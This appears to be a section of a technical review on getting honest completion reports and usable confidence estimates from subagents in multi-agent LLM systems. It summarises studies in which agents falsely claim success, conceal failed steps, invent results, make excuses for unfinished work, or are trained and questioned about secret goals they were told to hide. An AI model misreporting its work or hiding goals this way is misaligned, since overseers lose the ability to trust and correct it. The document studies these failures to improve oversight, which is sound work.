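The most direct test would be to run one pipeline on the same tasks with and without self-reports, changing nothing else, and compare the final results. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that most benchmarks measure whether agents succeed, not whether they signal a likely failure. However, several experiments test part of the question.

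Orzechowski and colleagues compared trusting an agent's claim of completion with checking the actual result. Seven models each attempted the file-copying task eight times, and a separate program checked every three seconds whether the file had arrived within a 30-second deadline. The file arrived in time in 33 of the 56 runs. The agents claimed success in 21 of the 23 runs that missed the deadline, and did not claim success in 9 of the 33 that met it.

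From these figures, 47% of the runs with a claim of success had missed the deadline, compared with 41% of all runs. With so few runs, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the claims helped. Telling the agents to look at the result would not have been enough, because 20 of the 21 false claims came after the agent had looked. In six cases the agent had seen that the file was missing and reported success anyway. In others it mistook a successful request for a successful transfer, or read the size of the whole folder instead of the file.

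In a second set of runs, the separate program decided when the task was complete. If it wasn't, the program either sent the agent back or waited. All 56 ordinary copying tasks eventually succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. When the researchers delayed transfers beyond the deadline, 53 of 56 tasks still succeeded, though late, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that completion was unverified. Model costs rose by between 5% and 17% for the two models with recorded charges.

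This is good evidence that acting on accurate information about failures improves results. But the information came from observing the storage service. Orzechowski and colleagues use "self-report" to mean what we call a completion report here, and they did not ask the agents to list their doubts or shortcuts. Their method also needs a result that a program can observe, such as a file of the right size, which many subtasks don't produce.

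#### Telling the next agent where the error is

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent responds when it learns that a message contains an error. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent with the relevant evidence gave the final one. Seeing the draft led the second agent to a wrong answer in 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 cases it could solve alone. In those cases, it usually copied the draft's specific mistake. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no detectable difference on the main question-answering test.

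The researchers then added different warnings. A warning that identified the actual error helped most. A generic warning helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place did not help. This suggests that a subagent that reports "the third calculation may use the wrong exchange rate" would help the orchestrator much more than one that reports "please verify these results".

Gong and colleagues also tried removing the draft altogether. On a test of writing database queries, removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but removing correct ones lowered it by about 21. Removal breaks even when a fraction *l* / (*g* + *l*) of the removed drafts are wrong, where *g* is the gain from removing wrong drafts and *l* is the loss from removing correct ones. That is about 66% here. On another test, where removing wrong drafts gained only 1.7 points, the break-even share was 94%. In the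 worked example above, a flag is right 87% of the time when subagents admit 80% of failures. That would justify discarding flagged results on the first test but not the second, so checking them is safer.

The warnings in this experiment came from researchers who already knew the right answers. The results therefore show roughly how much an accurate disclosure could help, but not whether a subagent would provide one.

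Less reliable signals can make results worse. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave an orchestrator two measures of uncertainty calculated from its subagents' answers. Using both measures produced the best results, but using either one alone produced worse results than using neither. One measure let through answers that were on the right topic but reached the wrong conclusion, and the other missed errors that were fluent and consistent.

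A few well-chosen checks may work as well as many routine ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when the system checked only the closing phase of the work (4% of their steps), and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step (21% of their steps). The difference is small, and the system chose when to check based on the phase of the task, not on anything an agent reported.

#### HTN-Orchestrate

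The system closest to the arrangement in this section is HTN-Orchestrate, which Deng, Huang and colleagues described in a paper of the same name in October 2026. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a tree of subtasks that records which ones depend on others. A planner builds the tree, and each subtask at the end of a branch has its own orchestrator, which can run up to three subagents at a time.

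Each research subagent must submit a structured report of what it investigated and found, including its evidence, a confidence number between 0 and 1, and any conflicts between sources. The report also marks each requirement of the question as supported, contradicted or unresolved. After reading the reports, the orchestrator can send out more subagents, wait for others to finish, or stop. If a report reveals a gap, the orchestrator can order a search aimed at it. If no solution looks plausible under the current plan, the planner can keep the supported findings and build a new tree, but only once.

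On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions, HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.73% correctly. A single agent with the same underlying model answered 73.93%, and a simpler orchestrated team answered 87.28%. Both teams' orchestrators used subagents' reports to guide later assignments, so the 2.45-point gap between the teams does not measure the value of using reports this way.

Deng and colleagues then removed one feature at a time on 200 of the questions:

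| Version | Correct answers | Right only with the full system | Right only with the reduced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 184 (92.0%) | – | – |
| Whole plan fixed before any results arrive | 181 (90.5%) | 8 | 5 |
| One subagent per subtask, with no orchestrator | 179 (89.5%) | 12 | 7 |
| No rebuilding of the plan | 179 (89.5%) | 9 | 4 |

All three changes point in the expected direction, but the differences are too small to establish much. Each version ran once per question. The most lopsided comparison was 9 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

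A larger experiment with the same design would still not isolate the effect of the self-reports, because none of the three changes removed the unresolved requirements, confidence numbers or conflicts from the report form. The second change comes closest, since it removes the orchestrator that reads reports and orders follow-up work. But it also removes the extra subagents, which could improve accuracy just by doing more research.

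Individual cases are ambiguous for a similar reason. In one, the system had to find the third song on a music blog's list. Its first plan did not find the right post, and it built a new plan using the candidates it had already collected and rejected. It then found the correct song, while a version that could not replan gave a wrong answer. But the first attempt had also run out of time, which the software could detect without a report. The orchestrator is also instructed to have a verifier confirm any complete answer before stopping, whether or not a subagent has expressed doubt. A subagent's disclosure may therefore change where the orchestrator searches next more often than whether it checks an answer.

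HTN-Orchestrate would still be a convenient place to run the missing test. Researchers could save the subagents' reports, delete the disclosures from one copy, and let the orchestrator continue from each version with the same budget. They would also need a third copy that replaces the disclosures with uninformative text of the same length, because the length of the replacement can affect performance. When Bu and colleagues replaced a faulty message with one short neutral line, their main model did about as well as before, but it did clearly worse when the neutral text was as long as the original message.

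## Writing the request for a report

Gong and colleagues found that a warning helps an orchestrator most when it identifies the actual problem. Ordinary completion reports seldom contain such a specific warning, so the developer has to ask for one. The subagent's answer depends on what the developer asks, how the subagent has to answer, and when it receives the request.

### What to ask

The simplest request is a general one, such as "report any problems". The prompts in OverclaimBench included a similar request, yet Smyth and colleagues found that few agents with a gap in their review admitted it. An agent can respond truthfully to such a request by describing what it did and leaving out what it didn't do.

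A direct question about completion seems to work better, judging by how readily Greenblatt's agents admitted to him that they had not finished. But in his essay for Redwood Research, he also reports that the agents often made excuses when an AI reviewer, rather than a human, pointed out missing work. They called it future work or a documented limitation, or cited nonexistent time limits. An orchestrator that asks Greenblatt's question may therefore get a less candid answer than he did.

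Direct questions sometimes fail when humans ask them, too. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a programmer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and the feature was functional. The programmer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed. The agent said it had run checks, but the programmer had not asked to see them.

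The orchestrator can turn the assignment into a list of requirements and ask the subagent to mark each one as met, unmet or unsure, with evidence. The requirements should describe the result the orchestrator needs as well as the steps for getting there. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the changes never reached the pull request (a proposal to add changes to a program) it was supposed to update.

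In another case, an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. Both agents had done real work and could have listed it accurately. Asking for a report on a requirement such as "the page shows all the results" would have covered the part that was missing.

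Evidence matters most for requirements marked as met. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. All nine reports that the records did not support were claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure, though with so small a sample, the true error rate for such reports could still be as high as about 13%. The result suggests that an orchestrator can usually act on "unmet" without proof and should ask for proof only of "met".

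The evidence also has to be about the version the subagent delivers. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend attaching a short receipt to each result, with a status, a claim, the files and line numbers that support it, and the commands the agent ran. The orchestrator can then reject bad work before starting the next step.

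### The two parts of a confession

OpenAI has developed a layout that combines a list of requirements with a more open question. The model gives a self-report, called a "confession", after its main answer, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The first lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and analyses whether the answer met them. The second lists uncertainties and conflicts, including ambiguous instructions, safety issues and judgement calls.

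In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even when the count was wrong. In its confession, it gave each objective a "Result" line and a "Why" line. It marked the objective of describing a new sport as fully met and quoted the relevant sentences. It marked the word-count objective as not met, noting that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that the labels were only an attempt to comply.

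This layout needs a small change for subagents. In a confession, the model lists the objectives, so it could omit an instruction it had forgotten. The orchestrator wrote the assignment, so it can supply the main requirements, and the subagent can add any others it inferred.

The orchestrator should also read both parts of the report. When Barak and colleagues graded confessions, they distinguished those in which the model marked an objective as failed because of the bad behaviour from those in which it mentioned the behaviour only elsewhere, such as under uncertainties. An orchestrator that read only the statuses would miss the second group. Before the confession training, the model was also more likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved when it had, so "unsure" from a model without that training is a good reason to check.

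Another limitation of a fixed form, which Barak and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may answer every question honestly and still not disclose a problem nobody thought to ask about. A final open question, such as whether anything else would change how the orchestrator should use the result, can catch some of these problems.

### Leaving room for "not done"

Developers like fixed formats because programs can read them easily, but a format can also make it harder to report a failure. Guo and colleagues tested this on three of the models that had most often concealed failures in their impossible tasks. In one test, they removed the requirement to answer in a set format, such as a choice from a list. In a separate test, they told the agents not to guess or simulate results and to report anything abnormal promptly. The table shows how often the agents concealed the failure:

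| Model | Set format required | Set format removed | No added instruction | Told not to guess and to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-k2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

Both changes helped considerably, but neither solved the problem. The different starting rates indicate that the two tests used different mixes of tasks, so the results don't show which change works better or how much they would help if combined. They also don't show whether the instruction would cause false alarms.

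Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, studied the effect of format more closely. He showed 13 models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Each model answered in prose, in a form where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and in a form that required a definite answer in every field. The percentages show how often the models made up a reaction:

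| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It was almost always honest in prose, always made something up when the form required an answer, and was honest again when the form gave it an alternative to answering. Haiku and Opus mostly avoided making things up in the form that required an answer by refusing to fill it in. Refusing is honest, but a program that expects a completed form would treat it as a malfunction.

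The type of field also mattered. In a second test, the form asked about a customer's phone call that no one had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from the fixed list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A report form should therefore have a status for work the subagent did not do, another for results it is unsure about, and a text field for the reason.

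Letting a model answer "insufficient evidence" is not enough for every model. The open-weight models rarely gave that answer, even when the software restricted their output to valid forms that included it. Written instructions were not a reliable substitute. Usman told six models not to infer the public's mood, and in the strict form this made no difference to four of them, though he ran only ten trials per model. Guo and colleagues' instruction worked better, possibly because their agents usually had somewhere to explain the problem. Usman's questions were about documents, not the models' own work, so a developer should test a report form on subtasks known to have failed before relying on it.

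Fixed choices can be useful when the honest answer is one of them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, then gave it secret goals along with its ordinary tasks, told it to keep the goals confidential, and questioned it afterwards. Questioning worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a secret goal, then asked increasingly open questions about what the goal was. When they began with more open wording instead, the model more often denied having a goal or refused to answer. They also had the impression that full statements worked better as options than "yes" and "no".

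Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals. Some of the secret goals, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that models are more reluctant to call their behaviour "harmful" than "non-compliant". This suggests asking a subagent first which requirements it did not meet and then what happened, in words that don't accuse it of misconduct. The evidence for this order is indirect, because the model had special training and was hiding a goal that someone had given it. Without the training, it revealed nothing under the same questioning.

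### When to ask

An orchestrator can invite questions before the work starts, ask for updates during it, or request a report at the end. Superpowers, a set of instructions for coding agents, does all three. Its *Implementer prompt* tells the subagent to raise any questions about the requirements before it begins, speak up if it encounters something unexpected, and review its own work before reporting back.

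Early questions can prevent wasted work, especially when an assignment is ambiguous. A confession comes too late to do this because, as Barak and colleagues note, it reports misbehaviour after the fact instead of preventing it.

Updates during the work may also reveal failures that a final report would omit. In the upward-deception experiment, some agents had to download a document and then complete a second task. When Guo and colleagues removed the second task, the share of agents that concealed the failed download fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 90% to 76.3% for Kimi-k2, but only from 62.5% to 60% for GLM-4.5. They suggest that the second task had given the agents something positive to report instead. They did not test asking for a status after each step, but it might have a similar effect. It would not necessarily stop agents from making up files, since the share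 that did so without the second task stayed the same for one model and rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for the other two.

Interim reports are probably most useful on long subtasks. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 tended to stop early and oversell its work after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. An orchestrator that asks for a status report before that point will at least know which parts were finished when it asked.

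Asking at the end lets the subagent look back over everything it did. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession, unlike a separate reviewer, can draw on the internal computations behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this access makes confessions more accurate, but it is a reason to resume the same subagent instead of giving its transcript to a new one.

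A request can combine these choices by letting the subagent ask questions at any time and having it give a one-line status after each major step and fill in the full form at the end. For a short subtask, the final form is probably enough.

### How protocols and frameworks represent failure

Software that connects agents already has standard labels for a task's state, but most describe how a run ended rather than how much of the work is done. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets separately built agents assign tasks to each other. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, where "rejected" means the agent decided not to do it. It can also pause because the agent needs more information or authentication. These two states suit a subagent that has an unclear instruction or lacks access.

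A2A has no state for partly finished work. "Completed" means the task finished successfully and "failed" means it finished with an error, so neither describes a subagent that opened six of its ten files and stopped. The subagent can explain this in a message attached to the status, but the message is optional.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, uses "completed" more broadly. Its extension for long-running tasks marks a task "completed" even when a tool returns an error, and "failed" only when the error is in the protocol that carries the messages. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as a clearer separation between the two kinds of error. But in an earlier version of the Model Context Protocol's software kit, "failed" included tool errors. An orchestrator written for the old meaning that retries only failed tasks would now miss tool errors.

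Anthropic's software kit for building agents also reports how a run ended. *Stop reasons* lists a success result and separate errors for reaching the turn limit, exceeding the budget, failing during execution, and using up the allowed attempts to produce output in the required structure. A subagent that skips four files and then ends normally would still return a success. One that refuses to fill in a dishonest form might end with the error for output structure, which doesn't include its reason for refusing.

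Superpowers has labels that are closer to a self-report. According to *Subagent driven development*, its subagents return one of four statuses:

- DONE sends the work to a reviewer, who compares it with the specification.
- DONE_WITH_CONCERNS means that the work is complete but the subagent has doubts. The orchestrator resolves doubts about correctness or scope before the review and simply notes minor observations.
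- NEEDS_CONTEXT tells the orchestrator to supply missing information and assign the task again.
- BLOCKED tells it to find out why the subagent cannot finish, for example because it lacks context or the task requires more reasoning.

Even work marked DONE goes to a reviewer, so the system does not depend entirely on the subagent's honesty. But these labels also apply to the whole task, so a subagent with six finished files and four unopened ones still has to choose a single label. A developer can keep the standard status for the run and put the list of requirements in the accompanying message or result.

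### A report from subagent 7

In the security review, the orchestrator could end each assignment with this request:

> Mark each requirement as met, unmet or unsure. Give evidence for "met" and a reason for "unmet" or "unsure". Then list any uncertainties, conflicting instructions or judgement calls, and anything else that would change how I should use your result.

If subagent 7 answered honestly, its report might look like this (the file names and details are invented):

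| Requirement | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open and review all ten files | Unmet | I opened six. I did not open `payment_methods.py`, `exports.py`, `receipts.py` or `webhooks.py`. |
| Give the file and line of every flaw found | Met | `refunds.py`, line 41: an error message shows an internal account number. `sessions.py`, line 88: users stay logged in longer than the policy allows. |
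| Run the scanning tool on all ten files | Unmet | It timed out and returned no results. I did not run it again. |
| Confirm that only authorised staff can read customer records | Unsure | The check in `accounts.py`, lines 20–37, looks adequate, but it depends on server settings that I do not have. |

**Uncertainties and conflicts:** The assignment does not say whether to review test accounts. I left them out.

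**Anything else:** I judged the four unopened files by their names. `payment_methods.py` may handle card numbers, so someone should read it first.

The orchestrator can now assign the four files to another subagent, run the scanner again, supply the server settings and ask the company about the test accounts. The new subagent would start with `payment_methods.py`, the file that exposes the card numbers.

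## Getting usable estimates of confidence

In the invented report above, subagent 7 admitted that it left four files unopened and marked the access check as "unsure". The subagent knows which files it opened, so it only has to be honest about them. But even an honest subagent can only estimate whether the access check works.

The orchestrator can ask a subagent for the probability that it succeeded. In the earlier example, checking a result was worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeded 22%, so the orchestrator could use reliable estimates to decide which results to check. Reliable estimates need both calibration and discrimination, and a subagent's estimates can have either without the other.

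### Calibration and discrimination

A subagent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and expected calibration error measures how far it falls short of this. To calculate the error, researchers group results with similar stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Discrimination is the ability to give failures lower numbers than successes. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every success ranked above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

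The Brier score reflects both properties. If *cᵢ* is the confidence in result *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when that result is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score over *N* results is

(1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a result has a chance *p* of being right and the subagent states *c*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

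which is lowest when *c* = *p*. A subagent therefore can't expect to improve its score by exaggerating or understating its confidence, which makes the Brier score suitable as a training reward.

The table compares three invented subagents. Each completes 100 subtasks, of which 70 succeed, and the orchestrator can afford to check 40 results.

| Subagent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Failures found in 40 checks |
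|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 12 of 30, on average |
| B | 90% on 60 (54 succeed), 40% on 40 (16 succeed) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |
| C | 99% on 60 (54 succeed), 90% on 40 (16 succeed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |

Subagent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help an orchestrator decide what to check. Subagent C's ranking is as useful as B's, although C has the worst Brier score. However, an orchestrator might take C's numbers literally, conclude that no result has more than a 10% chance of failure, and check nothing.

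The orchestrator can fix this with records of past results. If C was right 90% of the time when it reported 99% confidence, and 40% of the time when it reported 90%, the orchestrator can substitute those figures, which makes C's estimates as good as B's. This procedure, called recalibration, can't help with A, which gives every result the same number.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. A typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

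A separate instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record of the work so far. At the end, it saw the finished change and could explore the modified program. In a variant of this last stage, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

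Each cell shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

| Model | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Discrimination was weak everywhere, and slightly worse for all three models after they saw the finished code than before. These declines were not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may distract the model from what makes the task hard. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended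 on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

For an orchestrator, the main limitation is that the estimates didn't come from the instance that did the work. The experiment shows how well a model can judge the difficulty of a task or the quality of finished code. A subagent reporting on its own result could be better informed, because it would also know, for example, whether it had run the tests.

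Models are much better calibrated on single questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.14 for Opus 4.5 on question answering, compared with 0.37 when it judged finished code in the coding experiment. The later Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Part of the difference between question answering and coding may come from difficulty, since Opus 4.5 answered about 75% of the questions correctly and so had less room to be overconfident.

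Newer models can still be very overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time.

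The model's ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. The model closely resembled subagent C, although nine successes are too few to measure its ranking precisely.

### Doubt partway through a task

If the orchestrator knew halfway through that a subtask would fail, it could stop the subtask and save the remaining cost. In the coding experiment, the models' confidence fell as they worked. Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT-5.2-Codex's dropped from 67% to 47%.

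But confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points) than in the failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

GPT-5.2-Codex was close to a real example of subagent A. At the three-quarter mark, its average estimate was only 12 points too high, but its AUROC was 0.53. Its estimates had become more realistic on average, but it had not gotten better at telling which tasks were going wrong.

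*Last Step Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in long research tasks. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence midway doesn't reliably show whether the final answer will be right. An orchestrator that cancelled subagents whenever their confidence dropped would throw away many good results. A concrete obstacle, such as a missing permission, is a better reason to intervene.

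### Looking for bugs, and correcting the numbers

Telling the estimator to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one task, a solution that failed had added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary estimator judged the one-line change reasonable and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting estimator gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output.

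An orchestrator needs this kind of improvement, because the lower estimate came from finding a real fault. But a prompt can also make a model more pessimistic about everything. That seems to have happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones. With Gemini and Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more on failures (18 and 16 points) than on successes (5 and 8), though with so few tasks this could be chance. The extra scrutiny also raised the cost of an estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

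The same distinction appears when models simply accept or reject work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of incorrect work and 58% of correct work. Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of incorrect work and 8% of correct work, so a rejection from Opus 5.5 was stronger evidence that the work was wrong.

If the aim is only to lower confidence estimates to a realistic level, recalibration takes fewer resources. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 23,391 answers to competition mathematics problems by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model's average confidence was 79%, but only 52% of its answers were right. The researchers used part of the data to measure how often answers at each confidence level were right, then corrected the estimates in the rest. Calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008.

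Recalibration greatly changed the results of applying a confidence cut-off. Originally, 75% of the answers had a stated confidence of at least 70%, but only 59% of those were right. After recalibration, 14% met the same cut-off, and 91% of those were right. The AUROC stayed at 0.72 because recalibration adjusts the stated confidences without adding information about which answers are better.

Recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates in the coding experiment also brought their calibration error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But the ordinary estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, so the corrected ones were probably all close to the overall success rate of 35%. An orchestrator could learn from them that GPT-5.2-Codex usually fails at such tasks, but not which results to check.

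### Learning when to hedge through collaborative self-play

Better discrimination has to come from the model or from new evidence. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) tried to teach discrimination through collaborative self-play, in which copies of a model work as a team and share a reward. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. One copy, the asker, had no search tool. Of the two helpers, one could search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research.

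A training round worked as follows:

1. The asker received a factual question and passed it to both helpers.
2. Each helper could search its own source or rely on memory. It then sent back a reply marked either as an answer or as a hedge, meaning a guess.
3. The asker saw both replies and their markings, but not which helper had sent which, and gave a final answer.
4. The team earned a score for how closely the final answer matched the correct one, minus a small cost for each search.
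5. The researchers ran the team 32 times on each question and found the sequence of actions with the highest average score. If that average was high enough, they trained the model on the best run with that sequence. Averaging first made it less likely that they would reinforce a lucky guess.

They repeated the process three times, using the newly trained model each time. Nobody told the helpers when to hedge. But a helper that confidently gave a wrong answer could lead the asker to reject the other helper's correct one, which lowered everyone's score. Even before training, when one reply was an answer and the other a hedge, the asker relayed the more confident one 80% of the time.

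A simplified game shows when these incentives work. Suppose that after searching, the Wikipedia helper is right 80% of the time and the PubMed helper is right 30% of the time. A guess is right 25% of the time, and searching lowers a helper's reward by 0.1. If only the Wikipedia helper searches, the asker uses its answer, so the Wikipedia helper earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the PubMed helper earns 0.8. If both search and both sound confident, the asker has to pick at random, and each earns (0.8 + 0.3)/2 − 0.1 = 0.45. The PubMed helper therefore does better to guess and hedge when the Wikipedia helper searches. If both guessed, each would earn only 0.25, so the Wikipedia helper does better to search.

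This depends on the helpers having different strengths. If both sources are about equally good and worth searching, the game has two stable outcomes. A different helper does the search in each, and the incentives don't determine which helper should hedge.

Training made the agents much more selective about searching. The untrained model searched on at least about 97% of questions, while the trained model searched on 10% to 48%, depending on the source and the question set. Training improved accuracy when the source didn't suit the questions. With Wikipedia as its source, the model's score on biomedical questions rose from 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on one unfamiliar set of questions that suited Wikipedia, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.43, apparently because the trained model searched too little.

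The trained model was also better at hedging when it was likely to be wrong. It did this nearly as well as a version trained directly on labels for when to answer and when to hedge, though on unfamiliar questions neither did much better than the untrained model.

In another version, the asker could see which helper had sent each reply, and hedging became much less accurate. The asker could learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions however it marked its replies, so the helpers had less incentive to mark them carefully. An orchestrator can normally see which tools each subagent has, so developers using this method might have to hide that information during training.

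The evidence covers one small model, short factual questions and search tools. Scoring the team also required known correct answers, which many subtasks don't have. The researchers tested the trained model working alone, so the results show that it learned to hedge but don't measure how much a team gains from that.

### Training on how the whole task ends

For longer tasks, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had a small model state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. On simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare, as subagent A might, but the AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

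The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second simulated environment, it learned to tell them apart to some extent, but only early in an attempt. Confidence of this kind could help an orchestrator decide which of ten subtasks to check, but it would help less in choosing between two subagents' answers to the same subtask.

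### Confidence across several agents

A system can use confidence to route work, either by choosing between agents or by deciding where work goes next. When several agents answer the same question, the system can ask each to rate its confidence as a number, or it can use the share of agents that agree. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found that agreement can understate or overstate how likely an answer is to be right. If two of five independent agents give the same answer and the other three all differ from one another, the leading answer has only 40% of the vote but may well be right. If the agents read each other's answers first, all five may repeat one agent's mistake.

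One method compares the answers agents give independently with the answers they give after communicating. A small neural network uses the difference, along with data on which agents tend to fail together, to estimate the chance that the group is right. Averaged over five sets of questions, calibration error fell from 0.18 for the raw vote share to 0.06, and AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Simple recalibration of the vote share reduced the error almost as much, to 0.07, but left the AUROC at 0.73.

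The better estimates improved routing slightly. For each question, the system compared five ways of arranging the agents' communication and used the answer with the highest estimated chance of being right. This raised accuracy to 67.2%, compared with 65.2% for the best single arrangement. Choosing by vote share gave no improvement. The method takes a lot of compute because the system needs answers from all five arrangements before it can choose. The network also knew which set each question came from, and an orchestrator may not have a similar label for its subtasks.

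Choosing the most confident agent can do harm. Jiang and colleagues tested a system in which several copies of a model propose answers and the most confident one speaks next:

| Model and questions | AUROC | Most confident agent right | Random agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
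| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Even the confidence estimates with a respectable AUROC of 0.72 brought almost no benefit. One reason is that the copies usually succeeded or failed together, so choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have been right only 54.9% of the time. Another is that the AUROC was calculated across answers to different problems, while the system has to choose between answers to the same problem. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict which answers were right, its AUROC was 0.81, but it chose no better. It relied mostly on how many rounds the discussion had lasted, which was the same for every agent in a given round.

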